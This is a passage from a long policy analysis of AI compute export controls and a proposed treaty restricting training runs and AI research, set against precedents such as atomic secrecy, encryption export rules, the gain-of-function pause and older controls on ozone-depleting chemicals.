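The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP. Running its chips at half their top speed, a site of Horinger's size could finish a run that large in about seven hours, and Colossus 2 would need half an hour. Under that limit, neither owner would have much reason to keep so many chips together for training.

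Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the capital cost of the Horinger site at $6.4 billion for 170 megawatts of computing equipment, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. American sites use different chips and may cost more or less. If a quarter of the 56 gigawatts in the United States powered AI chips at Horinger's cost per gigawatt, the investment would exceed $500 billion.

Much of this equipment is also new. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, chips sold in the past 12 months provide a share of

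1 − 1/2.5 = 60 percent

of all the AI computing power ever sold. A sudden cap would therefore reach most owners before they had earned back what they paid. Waiting would not help, because the exposed investment grows every year. A cap that governments announced well in advance would do less damage, since companies could stop ordering chips for runs they would never be allowed to start.

How much of the money would be lost depends on how many of the chips could be used to run existing models, and at what price. Lenders would react before this was known. Nanos and colleagues report that after the November 2026 rule, banks put loans on hold for data-centre projects in Southeast Asia with links to Chinese customers, and some operators tried to sell their Nvidia chips. A worldwide cap would raise the same doubts about far more projects at once.

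### Ordinary costs and Scott's kind of failure

Most of these losses are ordinary costs of regulation. Any ban on a sale hurts the seller and helps competitors whom the ban does not cover. Economists could measure the damage, and legislators can weigh it against the benefit to national security, whereas nobody could measure or weigh the damage from DDT before the songbirds disappeared. A worldwide cap would put much more money at stake, but the losses would be of the same kind. Cottier and Bye note that villages made way for the Horinger data centres, but this is weak evidence against the controls, since China would presumably have built data centres for Nvidia's chips too.

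Suppliers dropped some customers without being told to, which is a less ordinary harm. Companies unsure where a rule ends will stay well clear of it, so even a narrow control affects business outside its scope. Still, this is a familiar result of strict liability, and clearer rules could reduce it.

The case of the H20 is closer to one of Scott's examples, the French tax on windows. Nvidia designed the chip around what the rule measured, and officials then extended the rule to cover it.

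The controls may also be using up what makes them effective, as the spruce plantations did. They work because Chinese developers depend on American chips and on the software and habits that have grown up around them. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, reports that developers spent years tuning their systems for Nvidia's software, while Huawei's users had to adapt everything themselves. DeepSeek has now published what its engineers learned from running a large service on Huawei chips. Scott called this kind of practical knowledge metis, and counting exported chips does not measure it.

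The equivalent of the foresters' second planting would be a Chinese chip industry good enough that an American refusal to sell no longer mattered. Huawei is still far from that, so the controls may yet achieve their purpose if their designers wanted only a few years' lead. If the controls are meant to last for decades, the loss of China's dependence on American technology is their most serious side effect so far.

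## What controls on technology do to researchers

A limit on computing power can't work for long if researchers keep finding ways to train the same models with fewer chips, so the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has two articles on research as well as its rules on hardware.

### What the draft treaty would forbid

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict research that brings superintelligence materially closer or makes compliance harder to verify. They name four kinds: better methods of training general-purpose AI, methods of training AI across scattered sites, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to manufacture those chips. A technical office would sort this work into controlled research, which governments monitor, and prohibited research, which nobody may do. Countries also could not assist prohibited research, including by funding, supervising, teaching or publishing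 it. A state university that offered a course on a prohibited training method could put its country in breach of the treaty.

Each country would set penalties severe enough to deter people, and an agency would keep in touch with researchers whose work is close to the forbidden topics. The United States and China could interview those researchers, track where they work and place auditors in their organisations. The number of people affected depends on how broadly officials apply these measures. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, while tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI.

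Some of those people would lose their jobs. The draft's commentary mentions a centre that Western governments and Russia set up in 1994 to pay former Soviet weapons scientists for peaceful work, but the treaty text does not require anyone to do the same for AI researchers.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check compliance. Some, such as whistleblower channels and signed statements from employees, would have little effect on a researcher's day. Monitoring software on work computers, official review of papers before publication, and secured offices where phones are banned would disrupt it far more. Scher also includes lie detectors and sting operations, and warns that governments could misuse such tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He guesses, calling the figure speculative, that effort on frontier AI research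 would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, partly because most people obey the law and investors would leave.

To limit the damage, the draft permits research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, as long as it does not advance AI's general abilities. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They hope the rules will do negligible damage to other fields, even if the rules have to be somewhat broad within AI.

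That boundary requires officials to predict what a piece of research will lead to. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer was about machine translation, so it would have looked like work on a particular application. Scher admits that such predictions are inherently difficult. The draft lets researchers ask for clarifications and changes, so officials could correct mistakes. But the technical body's director could also redraw the boundary immediately, under the same emergency power that covers the compute thresholds, and only governments could start a formal dispute.

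### Atomic secrecy from 1946

The United States has restricted whole subjects before. Its Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. People could publish such data only if a new Atomic Energy Commission decided that it was harmless, and they could go to prison for disclosing it without authorisation. Lawyers later called this information "born secret", because the restriction applies as soon as somebody has the idea, even if that person is a private citizen who has never seen a government document.

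The law soon affected publishing. In 1950 the physicist Hans Bethe wrote an article on the hydrogen bomb for *Scientific American*. The commission demanded cuts and had 3,000 printed copies of the magazine burned, although Bethe believed the information was already public. The law also held back the nuclear power industry, which had little to do with bombs. Congress had to revise the law in 1954 so that private companies could learn enough to build power stations.

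In 1979 a small magazine, *The Progressive*, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A journalist without a security clearance had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. A judge blocked publication for about six months. The government then dropped the case because another newspaper had printed similar material, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional.

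These episodes show that the law affected editors and journalists as well as weapons laboratories. They don't show how much harmless physics it prevented, because nobody records the experiments that people decided not to propose. For the same reason, it would be hard to measure how much harmless work a ban on AI research prevented.

### Cryptography and the Bernstein case

American export law classed strong encryption as a weapon until 1996, so a company needed a licence to sell it abroad. The rule was about products, but an encryption product is a set of written instructions, so the rule also affected researchers who wanted to publish their work. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption method. Officials eventually told him that he needed a licence for both the program and the academic paper that explained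 it.

Bernstein sued in 1995, and the department then gave up its claim over the paper. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that the program's source code was constitutionally protected speech and that the licensing system was unlawful. President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, which kept similar rules, and Bernstein had to challenge those too. He won again before an appeals panel in May 1999, by two votes to one. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but in January 2000 the government loosened the rules so that people could post source code online after notifying officials.

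The rules affected teaching too. Explaining a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, and Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, said this kept him from admitting foreign students to part of his course on computers and the law. In 2000 an appeals court ruled in his case that source code is protected speech. A ban on publishing AI training code would probably face the same objection in American courts.

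The best-measured harm fell on people who had never heard of the dispute. To sell software abroad, companies built in weak encryption that intelligence agencies could break, and it stayed in their products after the controls eased. In 2015, some fifteen years later, a team of computer scientists led by David Adrian showed that an attacker could force many web servers to use it. About 8 percent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable. As with DDT, the designers of the controls had no plan to measure this damage.

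### The pause on virus research

The most recent of these precedents began with a voluntary pause by scientists. In 2011, two teams altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The virus kills over half of the few people known to have caught it. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, recounts that 39 flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

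The government's own pause followed a series of accidents in federal laboratories, none of which involved this kind of experiment. From 17 October 2014, the National Institutes of Health gave no new money to certain "gain-of-function" projects, which give an organism new abilities, according to its *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014). The pause covered work that might make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The health department, HHS, stopped experiments already under way if it funded them by contract, and asked researchers with grants to pause theirs voluntarily.

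The word "mammals" made the rule apply to researchers it was not really meant for. MERS does not make mice ill, so researchers cannot use ordinary mice to test vaccines against it. NPR reported that Ralph Baric was altering the virus to make it harm mice as much as it harms people, and that the pause stopped him. Other MERS researchers were in the same position. At a public meeting in December 2014, they explained that their changes were unlikely to make the virus worse for humans, and persuaded a prominent critic of the bird flu experiments. The next day some of them learned they could continue, according to KPBS's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014).

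Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that the pause stopped 21 projects and that officials later exempted 10 of them. Officials had expected their review to take about a year, but the pause lasted until December 2017. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* (2017) cites the NIH director, Francis Collins, as saying that the remaining projects were probably obsolete by then. The temporary pause was in effect a permanent ban for those researchers, though the process did correct an error for the MERS group within two months.

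American rules on this research have since covered more organisms, though not always more projects.

| Date | What the rule covered |
|---|---|
| February 2013 | Work likely to let H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals through the air |
| August 2013 | The same kind of work on H7N9 bird flu as well |
| October 2014 | Work likely to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more dangerous or contagious in mammals |
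| December 2017 | Enhancing any pathogen until it is likely to be both highly contagious and highly dangerous in humans |
| July 2026 | Work on any pathogen, with federal funding banned for seven kinds of experiment |

The 2017 rule applied to experiments based on their likely results, not on a list of viruses, and it exempted surveillance and vaccine production. Some researchers objected that nobody can know the result of an experiment beforehand. Epstein replies that any rule meant to prevent a danger has to rely on reasonable expectations. The health department reviewed only four projects under the rule in seven years. Yet in a survey of biosafety staff, 63 of 361 said their institutions did work that might create pathogens covered by the rule. Either these staff misunderstood the rule's definition or most of the work it was meant to cover went unreviewed.

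Critics say the 2026 policy errs in the other direction. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects that officials paused in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, says the wording is so uncertain that the policy could be either too loose or too strict.

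This history suggests how hard it might be to agree on which work would "materially advance toward" superintelligence. Officials and scientists have worked for more than a decade on a definition of dangerous virus research, which is a much smaller field than AI research and poses a clearer danger. They still disagree about which experiments the definition covers.

### Skills that fade

A long ban may also change what researchers can do. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that the world could, in a sense, uninvent nuclear weapons. Documents and formulas preserve only part of what a weapons designer knows. The rest is tacit knowledge. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes their definition of it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". People acquire it, as they do Scott's metis, by doing the work beside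 others who already know how.

In a summary for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Later programmes had to relearn much of this. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but Britain still took more than five years from its 1947 decision to build a bomb to its first test. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if countries stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons for long enough, the designers would retire without successors, and anyone who wanted a bomb would have to reinvent part of the craft.

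This is good news for supporters of a ban. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse. But a country that keeps its weapons while its designers retire still needs people who can judge whether an old warhead is safe and would work.

The American government met a version of this problem in the 2000s, when it wanted to refurbish a warhead that contains a secret material called Fogbank. According to a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, the government's factories had kept few records of how they made the material, and almost everyone who knew had left. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the new material did not behave like the old. They eventually found that modern purification of the ingredients was removing an essential impurity, which the earlier workers had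 never known they needed.

AI research also depends partly on skills learned through practice. People who train large models learn to recognise when a run is going wrong and to judge which results from small experiments will hold up at larger sizes. If a treaty stopped them from practising, a secret project would have trouble recruiting. The treaty's own inspectors would also be hard to recruit, since they must be able to recognise a forbidden method in training code. The draft aims to delay advanced AI until people can build it safely, but building it would then require people who had trained large models, and after twenty years many of them would have retired.

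The comparison with weapons has limits. Much AI knowledge is already explicit, in published papers, code and models that anyone can download. AI systems are also taking over more of the research, and Scher notes that they are trivial to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. A stored model keeps its abilities without practice, so a ban could leave machines largely able to advance AI while people lost the skill needed to check their work. That is close to the opposite of what the ban's supporters would want.

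### What scarce computing power does already

Even without a treaty, access to chips determines what many researchers can study. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that companies' share of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 found that companies produced nearly 90 percent of notable models in 2024. University researchers can still study small models or ones that companies release, but few can check for themselves how a frontier model came to behave as it does.

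A cap on training would narrow this gap by holding companies back, without giving universities any more chips. It could also burden universities, since the draft treaty's inspections would cover any department with more than 16 H100s. A large company can hire lawyers and compliance staff to handle such rules more easily than a professor with four students can.

Scarcity also steers research towards efficiency. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on the H800, which Nvidia had designed for China with slower links between chips. In a 2025 paper, DeepSeek's engineers described how they arranged the model around those slow links, for example by sending each token to parts of the model on at most four machines. This is good evidence that the controls shaped the design, but weaker evidence that they sped up progress overall, because companies with plenty of chips also save money by using fewer. Anthropic's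 chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek's savings were roughly in line with the existing trend.

Universities also save computing power through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In the 2025 paper *s1*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues further trained an openly released model on 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from a Google model. It became much better at competition mathematics after 26 minutes on 16 H100s. If the chips ran at half their peak speed, the training used about 10^19 FLOP, a thousandth of the amount at which monitoring would begin under the draft treaty.

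Companies are already trying to stop rivals from learning in this way. The terms of the largest AI services forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Several companies also show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, partly so that competitors cannot train on the full text. This protects the companies' investment but also hides the reasoning from outside researchers who want to check a model's safety. Scher suggests that a treaty could go further and limit how much AI-generated text developers may use in training.

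### Researchers compared with villagers

The farmers whom the Tanzanian government moved in the 1970s had no say in where they went, and no court could stop the move. Researchers have usually been much better placed. Bernstein fought the American government for years and was still free to teach. Virologists won exemptions by explaining their work at a meeting, and they argued publicly about the riskiest experiments, with one group calling for a halt and another defending them. Biologists drew up their own limits on genetic engineering at the Asilomar conference in 1975. Many AI researchers also support some kind of limit, and some of them wrote the draft treaty.

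A researcher who dislikes a rule can also often leave. The virus pause applied only to federal funding, so a scientist could look for private money, move abroad or change subject. The draft treaty would deliberately block most of these options, because a ban that researchers could escape by crossing a border would not prevent superintelligence. It would also provide for tracking where some of them work. This would put them in a worse legal position than any group in the three precedents, except perhaps people who held atomic secrets.

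Researchers would then depend mainly on consultation for protection, and consultation favours established people. The MERS researchers could speak at a national meeting because they already had laboratories and grants. A student whose lectures omit a prohibited method cannot object, and neither can a small team whose idea officials misclassify.

A closer parallel with Scott's account of why plans fail is that officials would depend on researchers to tell them which work is dangerous and to notice when a rule has missed something, just as Soviet planners depended on farmers who knew the soil. Researchers who fear losing their careers have less reason to volunteer this information. The draft addresses part of the problem by providing a secure way to report accidental discoveries and by protecting whistleblowers. It does not let researchers appeal against a classification, or set a date on which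 a prohibition expires unless officials renew it. Adding either provision would let researchers correct mistakes like the one that stopped the MERS work, without removing the limits on training.

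## What compute controls do to states and the relations between them

A company can escape a rule on chip exports by renting chips abroad. Until November 2026, Chinese developers could legally rent Nvidia chips they were not allowed to buy, as long as the chips stayed in a data centre outside China. The American government then closed most of this route, but to do so it had to regulate the customers of data centres in other countries. This gave it new powers over companies at home and abroad and left other governments with less to decide for themselves.

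### The rule of November 2026

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo. A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. The United States claims this authority over foreign data centres because nearly all advanced AI chips depend on American technology.

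The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre in Norway bought its chips lawfully and later takes on a large Chinese customer, the owner then needs a licence. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), this applies even to an owner who had no part in the original purchase.

The firm gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the threshold is equivalent to

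12,000,000 / (1,000 × 16) = 750 H100s.

Running at half their top speed, 750 H100s could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in a little over three months. The rule therefore lets Chinese companies rent enough chips for a run of that size, but not for the much larger runs behind frontier models. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips among linked sites.

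Data-centre operators have to find out who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. They may also have to know what a customer is computing, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose which products or posts to show people.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. A supplier therefore needs a licence to export these chips to a Malaysian company, but not to an American company operating in Malaysia.

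Chip foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, face a stricter burden of proof. American rules already presumed that an advanced logic chip was a controlled AI chip unless the manufacturer could show otherwise. Under the new rule, manufacturers have fewer ways to show this when the designer comes from a country that needs a licence for AI chips. McGuire explains that the change is meant to stop Chinese shell companies from ordering AI chips from TSMC and Samsung. The Biden administration had introduced similar limits, but officials had not fully enforced them.

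Companies had almost no time to prepare. The bureau filed the rule on 16 November, it took effect three days later, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Data centres that were already serving large Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The bureau didn't even write the rule itself. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), officials credit the Treasury and the National Security Council. (An executive order has American agencies write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence".)

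Morrison Foerster sees a clear but uneven long-term expansion of these controls since October 2022. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* also argues that the "small yard" has in effect grown to include whole supply chains. The November rule supports both accounts, since officials extended it to rented chips because renting had become a way around the ban on buying. But it also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced. The United States has expanded its controls when people found substitutes, but has cut them back when enough companies and allies objected.

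### Enforcement that depends on the seller

The government cannot follow every chip, so it relies on companies to check their own customers. McGuire describes how this failed with Megaspeed, a cloud company registered in Singapore. In October 2023 the Commerce Department banned sales of AI chips anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China. Three weeks later a new Singaporean company took over Megaspeed, and four days after that Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers, almost no money and no experience of running data centres, yet it went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Suppliers shipped them without a licence because the company was Singaporean on paper.

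Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and that he could not answer for whom his customers sold to. McGuire considers the case at least a massive compliance failure and a warning against leaving enforcement to private companies.

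Sellers can also influence the officials who regulate them. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the China research firm Rhodium Group, cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the bureau. According to the same reports, the department delayed for months a proposal to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others were pressing for it. The department listed the company on 23 November, after the reports appeared. The order of events does not prove that the contact caused the pause. But an agency that relies largely on a seller to learn who has its chips is in a poor position to overrule that seller.

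Some routes remain legal. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. It is odd that a Chinese developer may be free to use a data centre in Texas this way when a Malaysian data centre owner now needs American permission to offer the same access.

### Government evaluators inside companies

Export rules govern who may have chips but not what American companies do with theirs. Members of Congress have proposed several laws that would regulate that use. One is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two House Democrats and a House Republican, which would regulate models and their developers instead of chips. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would place government evaluators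 inside AI companies. The government could also require limits on how fast AI abilities grow, though most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months.

The sponsors of the proposed AI safety legislation describe it as a minimum that states could exceed. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, they promise due process, civil penalties for violations, and emergency authority to stop a model only when it poses a serious and immediate danger.

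Some dangerous industries already have resident officials. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, and federal examiners work inside the largest banks. Evaluators who spend months beside the people training a model could learn things that no report would contain, including some of the practical knowledge that Scott says central authorities lack. They would also learn a lot about the plans of a few very valuable companies that now sell to the government. Much would depend on whom the evaluators answered to and whether they could publish what they found.

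Companies are also trying to shape these laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers. Hashim judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the least prescriptive of the serious bills in Congress, and thinks it could make keeping a dangerous model off the market legally harder. Anthropic has long argued for regulation, so its lobbying suggests that even a sympathetic company will try to limit officials' power over it.

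### Two forecasts of the computing gap

Rhodium Group tried to estimate how American policy will affect the balance between the United States and China. It compared the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power Chinese companies can use, including chips they rent abroad.

In one scenario, President Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the largest American cloud companies. The gap then peaks at seven times in 2027 and falls by 2030. In the other, the government strictly enforces its limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales to China, which doubles the 2027 gap from six times to twelve. The gap after that depends mostly on how many chips China can make for itself.

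| American policy | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

If American policy has no effect on Chinese production, strict enforcement leaves a larger gap whether that production grows quickly or slowly. But Huang and others argue that tighter controls push China to build its own industry faster. If they are right, the realistic choice could be between strict enforcement with fast Chinese growth and a transactional policy with slow growth, and both would leave a fivefold gap in 2030. Strict enforcement would then give the United States a larger lead for a few years, but by the end of the decade the lead would be no larger than under the transactional policy. The trade and company data so far suggest that the effect of controls on Chinese production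 lies somewhere between these two possibilities.

A gap in computing power is also not the same as a gap in ability, as DeepSeek's models have shown. Rhodium Group itself thinks a muddled policy between the two scenarios is most likely, partly because American officials fear Chinese retaliation.

The value of a temporary lead depends on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. If models become able to develop their successors without human help, the country ahead at that moment might gain a decisive advantage. If the effects are gradual, a few years' lead matters much less, and the lasting loss of China's dependence on American chips matters more.

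### Why slowing down at home can mean tighter controls abroad

The same question divides people who want to slow AI development. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and its methods for making AI behave as intended. Rhodium Group explains how the case for such restraint becomes a case for stricter export controls. If AI is dangerous enough to justify slowing its development, and whoever develops advanced AI first may gain a decisive advantage, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too.

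Suppose a rival is L months behind the leader and progresses at a fraction r of its normal speed. If the leader stops completely, the rival catches up after

L / r months.

A country with a six-month lead in AI can pause development for six months before a rival working at full speed catches up. If controls halve the rival's speed, the leader can pause for twelve. Tightening the controls further gives the leader more time for safety work, so people who want that time have a reason to support tighter controls even if they have no quarrel with China.

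The argument is weaker for short delays. A six-week pause uses up little of a lead measured in months, and Anthropic began its own without waiting for China. The argument also assumes that Chinese developers would not slow down by agreement or out of concern for their own safety. An agreement would remove the need to hold China back, but each side would then want to inspect the other's data centres. Lasting restraint over several years therefore seems to require either pressure on other states or access to their facilities.

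Chinese leaders are also unlikely to see a twelvefold gap as a safety measure. They cannot tell from outside whether an American government with that much more computing power will use the extra time to test its models or to build something decisive. They would trust an American promise to go slowly more if they could check it, which would again require inspection on the American side.

### The threat of sabotage

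In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state threatened by a rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI would sabotage the project, first covertly and in the extreme case by attacking data centres. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Since each side can sabotage the other's project, they think neither can safely bid for dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already roughly describes relations between the great powers.

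If they are right, a large lead in computing power is less useful than it looks. China would have more reason to interfere as the United States came closer to a decisive advantage, so strict export controls would raise the risk of attack as they widened the lead. The threat of sabotage might also partly replace a treaty, because leaders who expected it would have a reason to hold back even without inspectors.

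Nuclear deterrence rests on facts that both sides can see fairly well, such as whether missiles are in the air. A government could find it much harder to tell whether a rival's data centre is training an ordinary commercial model or one that could automate research, and the two sides have not agreed on a line that neither will cross. An unsure government might act against a harmless project, or wait until sabotage no longer worked. Copies of a finished model are also easy to store elsewhere, so an attack might delay a project without ending it. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that the arrangement could be unstable and recommend clearer communication about what would provoke a response. Their argument gives good reason to expect that states would be hostile to a rival's bid for dominance, but weaker reason to think this would keep the peace.

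### Countries with little computing power

Most governments have no part in this contest. Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu found that cloud companies keep AI chips in only about thirty countries. The other countries rent computing power from abroad or do without it, and they live under rules set mainly by the United States and China.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have made their position explicit. It sorted the world into eighteen close allies that could buy American chips almost freely, adversaries that could buy none, and all other countries, including EU members such as Poland, which would have had quotas. The November rule is narrower, but it threatens governments as well as companies. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond by restricting their imports or lowering their status in the American export control system. Malaysia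 would have to police its own data centres to America's satisfaction or risk losing trade that has nothing to do with AI.

Companies applied the rule more strictly than its text requires. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean press report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt all shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, although American-owned data centres there do not need a licence. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers that servers already on order could not be shipped.

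In principle these countries could buy from China instead. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run on Huawei's chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later, Bloomberg reported. The Commerce Department had warned the week before that using those chips anywhere might break American export rules. Chinese chips may become easier to buy as Huawei produces more, but a country that buys them risks losing access to American ones.

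A worldwide limit on training would treat these countries more equally in one respect, because nobody could train the largest models. A country without an AI industry would give up little and gain the same protection from a catastrophe as everyone else. But it would also lose the chance to build one, while the countries that already had powerful models kept them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would at first give it no seat on the Executive Council, and its data centres would still be within the council's reach if it refused to join.

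### How much coercion, and who can resist

Scott's third condition for a disaster is an authoritarian state willing to use its full coercive power. American chip controls fall well short of this. They work mainly by blocking sales, and nobody loses a home or a harvest because of a rejected licence. Wilful violations carry up to twenty years in prison, but the penalties apply to a small number of people in a specialised trade.

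More ambitious controls need more force. Fines can enforce a reporting rule, but a worldwide ban has to apply even to states that reject it, and the draft treaty allows members to bomb those states' data centres as a last resort. A worldwide ban would also give governments without independent courts new surveillance tools and an international duty to use them to monitor computers and researchers on their own territory.

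A democracy's controls can also increase coercion in other countries. The American restrictions gave the Chinese government another reason to direct what its technology companies buy, as it did when it kept out Nvidia's H20 chip. American policy is only part of the cause of this intervention.

The fourth condition, a civil society too weak to resist, is even further from the situation in the United States. The government dropped the AI Diffusion Rule after protests from companies and allied states, before enforcing any of it. In the midterm elections of November 2026, Democrats won control of Congress, and their leaders presented the result partly as a rebuke to an overly powerful technology lobby. That September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) had joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and more than a dozen other groups in a letter asking the Senate for binding safety standards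 and for states to keep the right to set stricter ones. The letter shows that these groups were free to lobby the government, and suggests that they did not fear controls on AI.

Courts offer less protection against export controls than against most American rules. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export decisions from the ordinary law under which companies challenge federal agencies. Companies can still argue that a control violates the Constitution, as Bernstein did with the encryption controls. Restrictions under other laws are easier to challenge in court, and in 2021 the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi persuaded a federal judge to suspend an American ban on investing in it.

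Rival states can resist too. China can refuse chips, restrict exports that American industry needs and subsidise its own producers. Rhodium Group expects fear of Chinese retaliation to keep the United States from fully enforcing its controls. Scott's account of Soviet and Tanzanian villages includes no opponent of comparable size.

But the ability to resist varies widely. Nvidia can call the agency that regulates it, and China can threaten trade. A small cloud company in Jakarta has no vote in American elections, little access to American courts and a government that Washington can punish for taking its side. The company's position is a milder form of the weakness Scott described, and it affects whether anybody corrects a mistake. Strong opponents tend to object to the harm a control does to them, so pressure from Nvidia could end a rule that was working while harm to small foreign companies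 went unnoticed. The company in Jakarta can send the Commerce Department a comment on the November rule until 19 January, but the department does not have to act on it.

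## Four older controls on technology and their side effects

The American chip controls are only four years old, too recent for slow damage like that in the German forests to have appeared. Governments have controlled ozone-depleting chemicals, lead in petrol, methamphetamine ingredients and nuclear materials for much longer. Each control had a technical target with fairly few suppliers, but their side effects varied widely, from polluted groundwater to a lasting division between states.

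### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that these gases would rise and destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Some shoppers boycotted spray cans, and the United States banned CFCs in most of them in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed the Montreal Protocol.

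The original treaty only required countries to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs and to stop increasing their production and consumption of three halons, gases used in fire extinguishers. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and a few other chemical companies made most of the rest. DuPont had long resisted regulation, but in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs, probably in part because it expected to sell the replacements.

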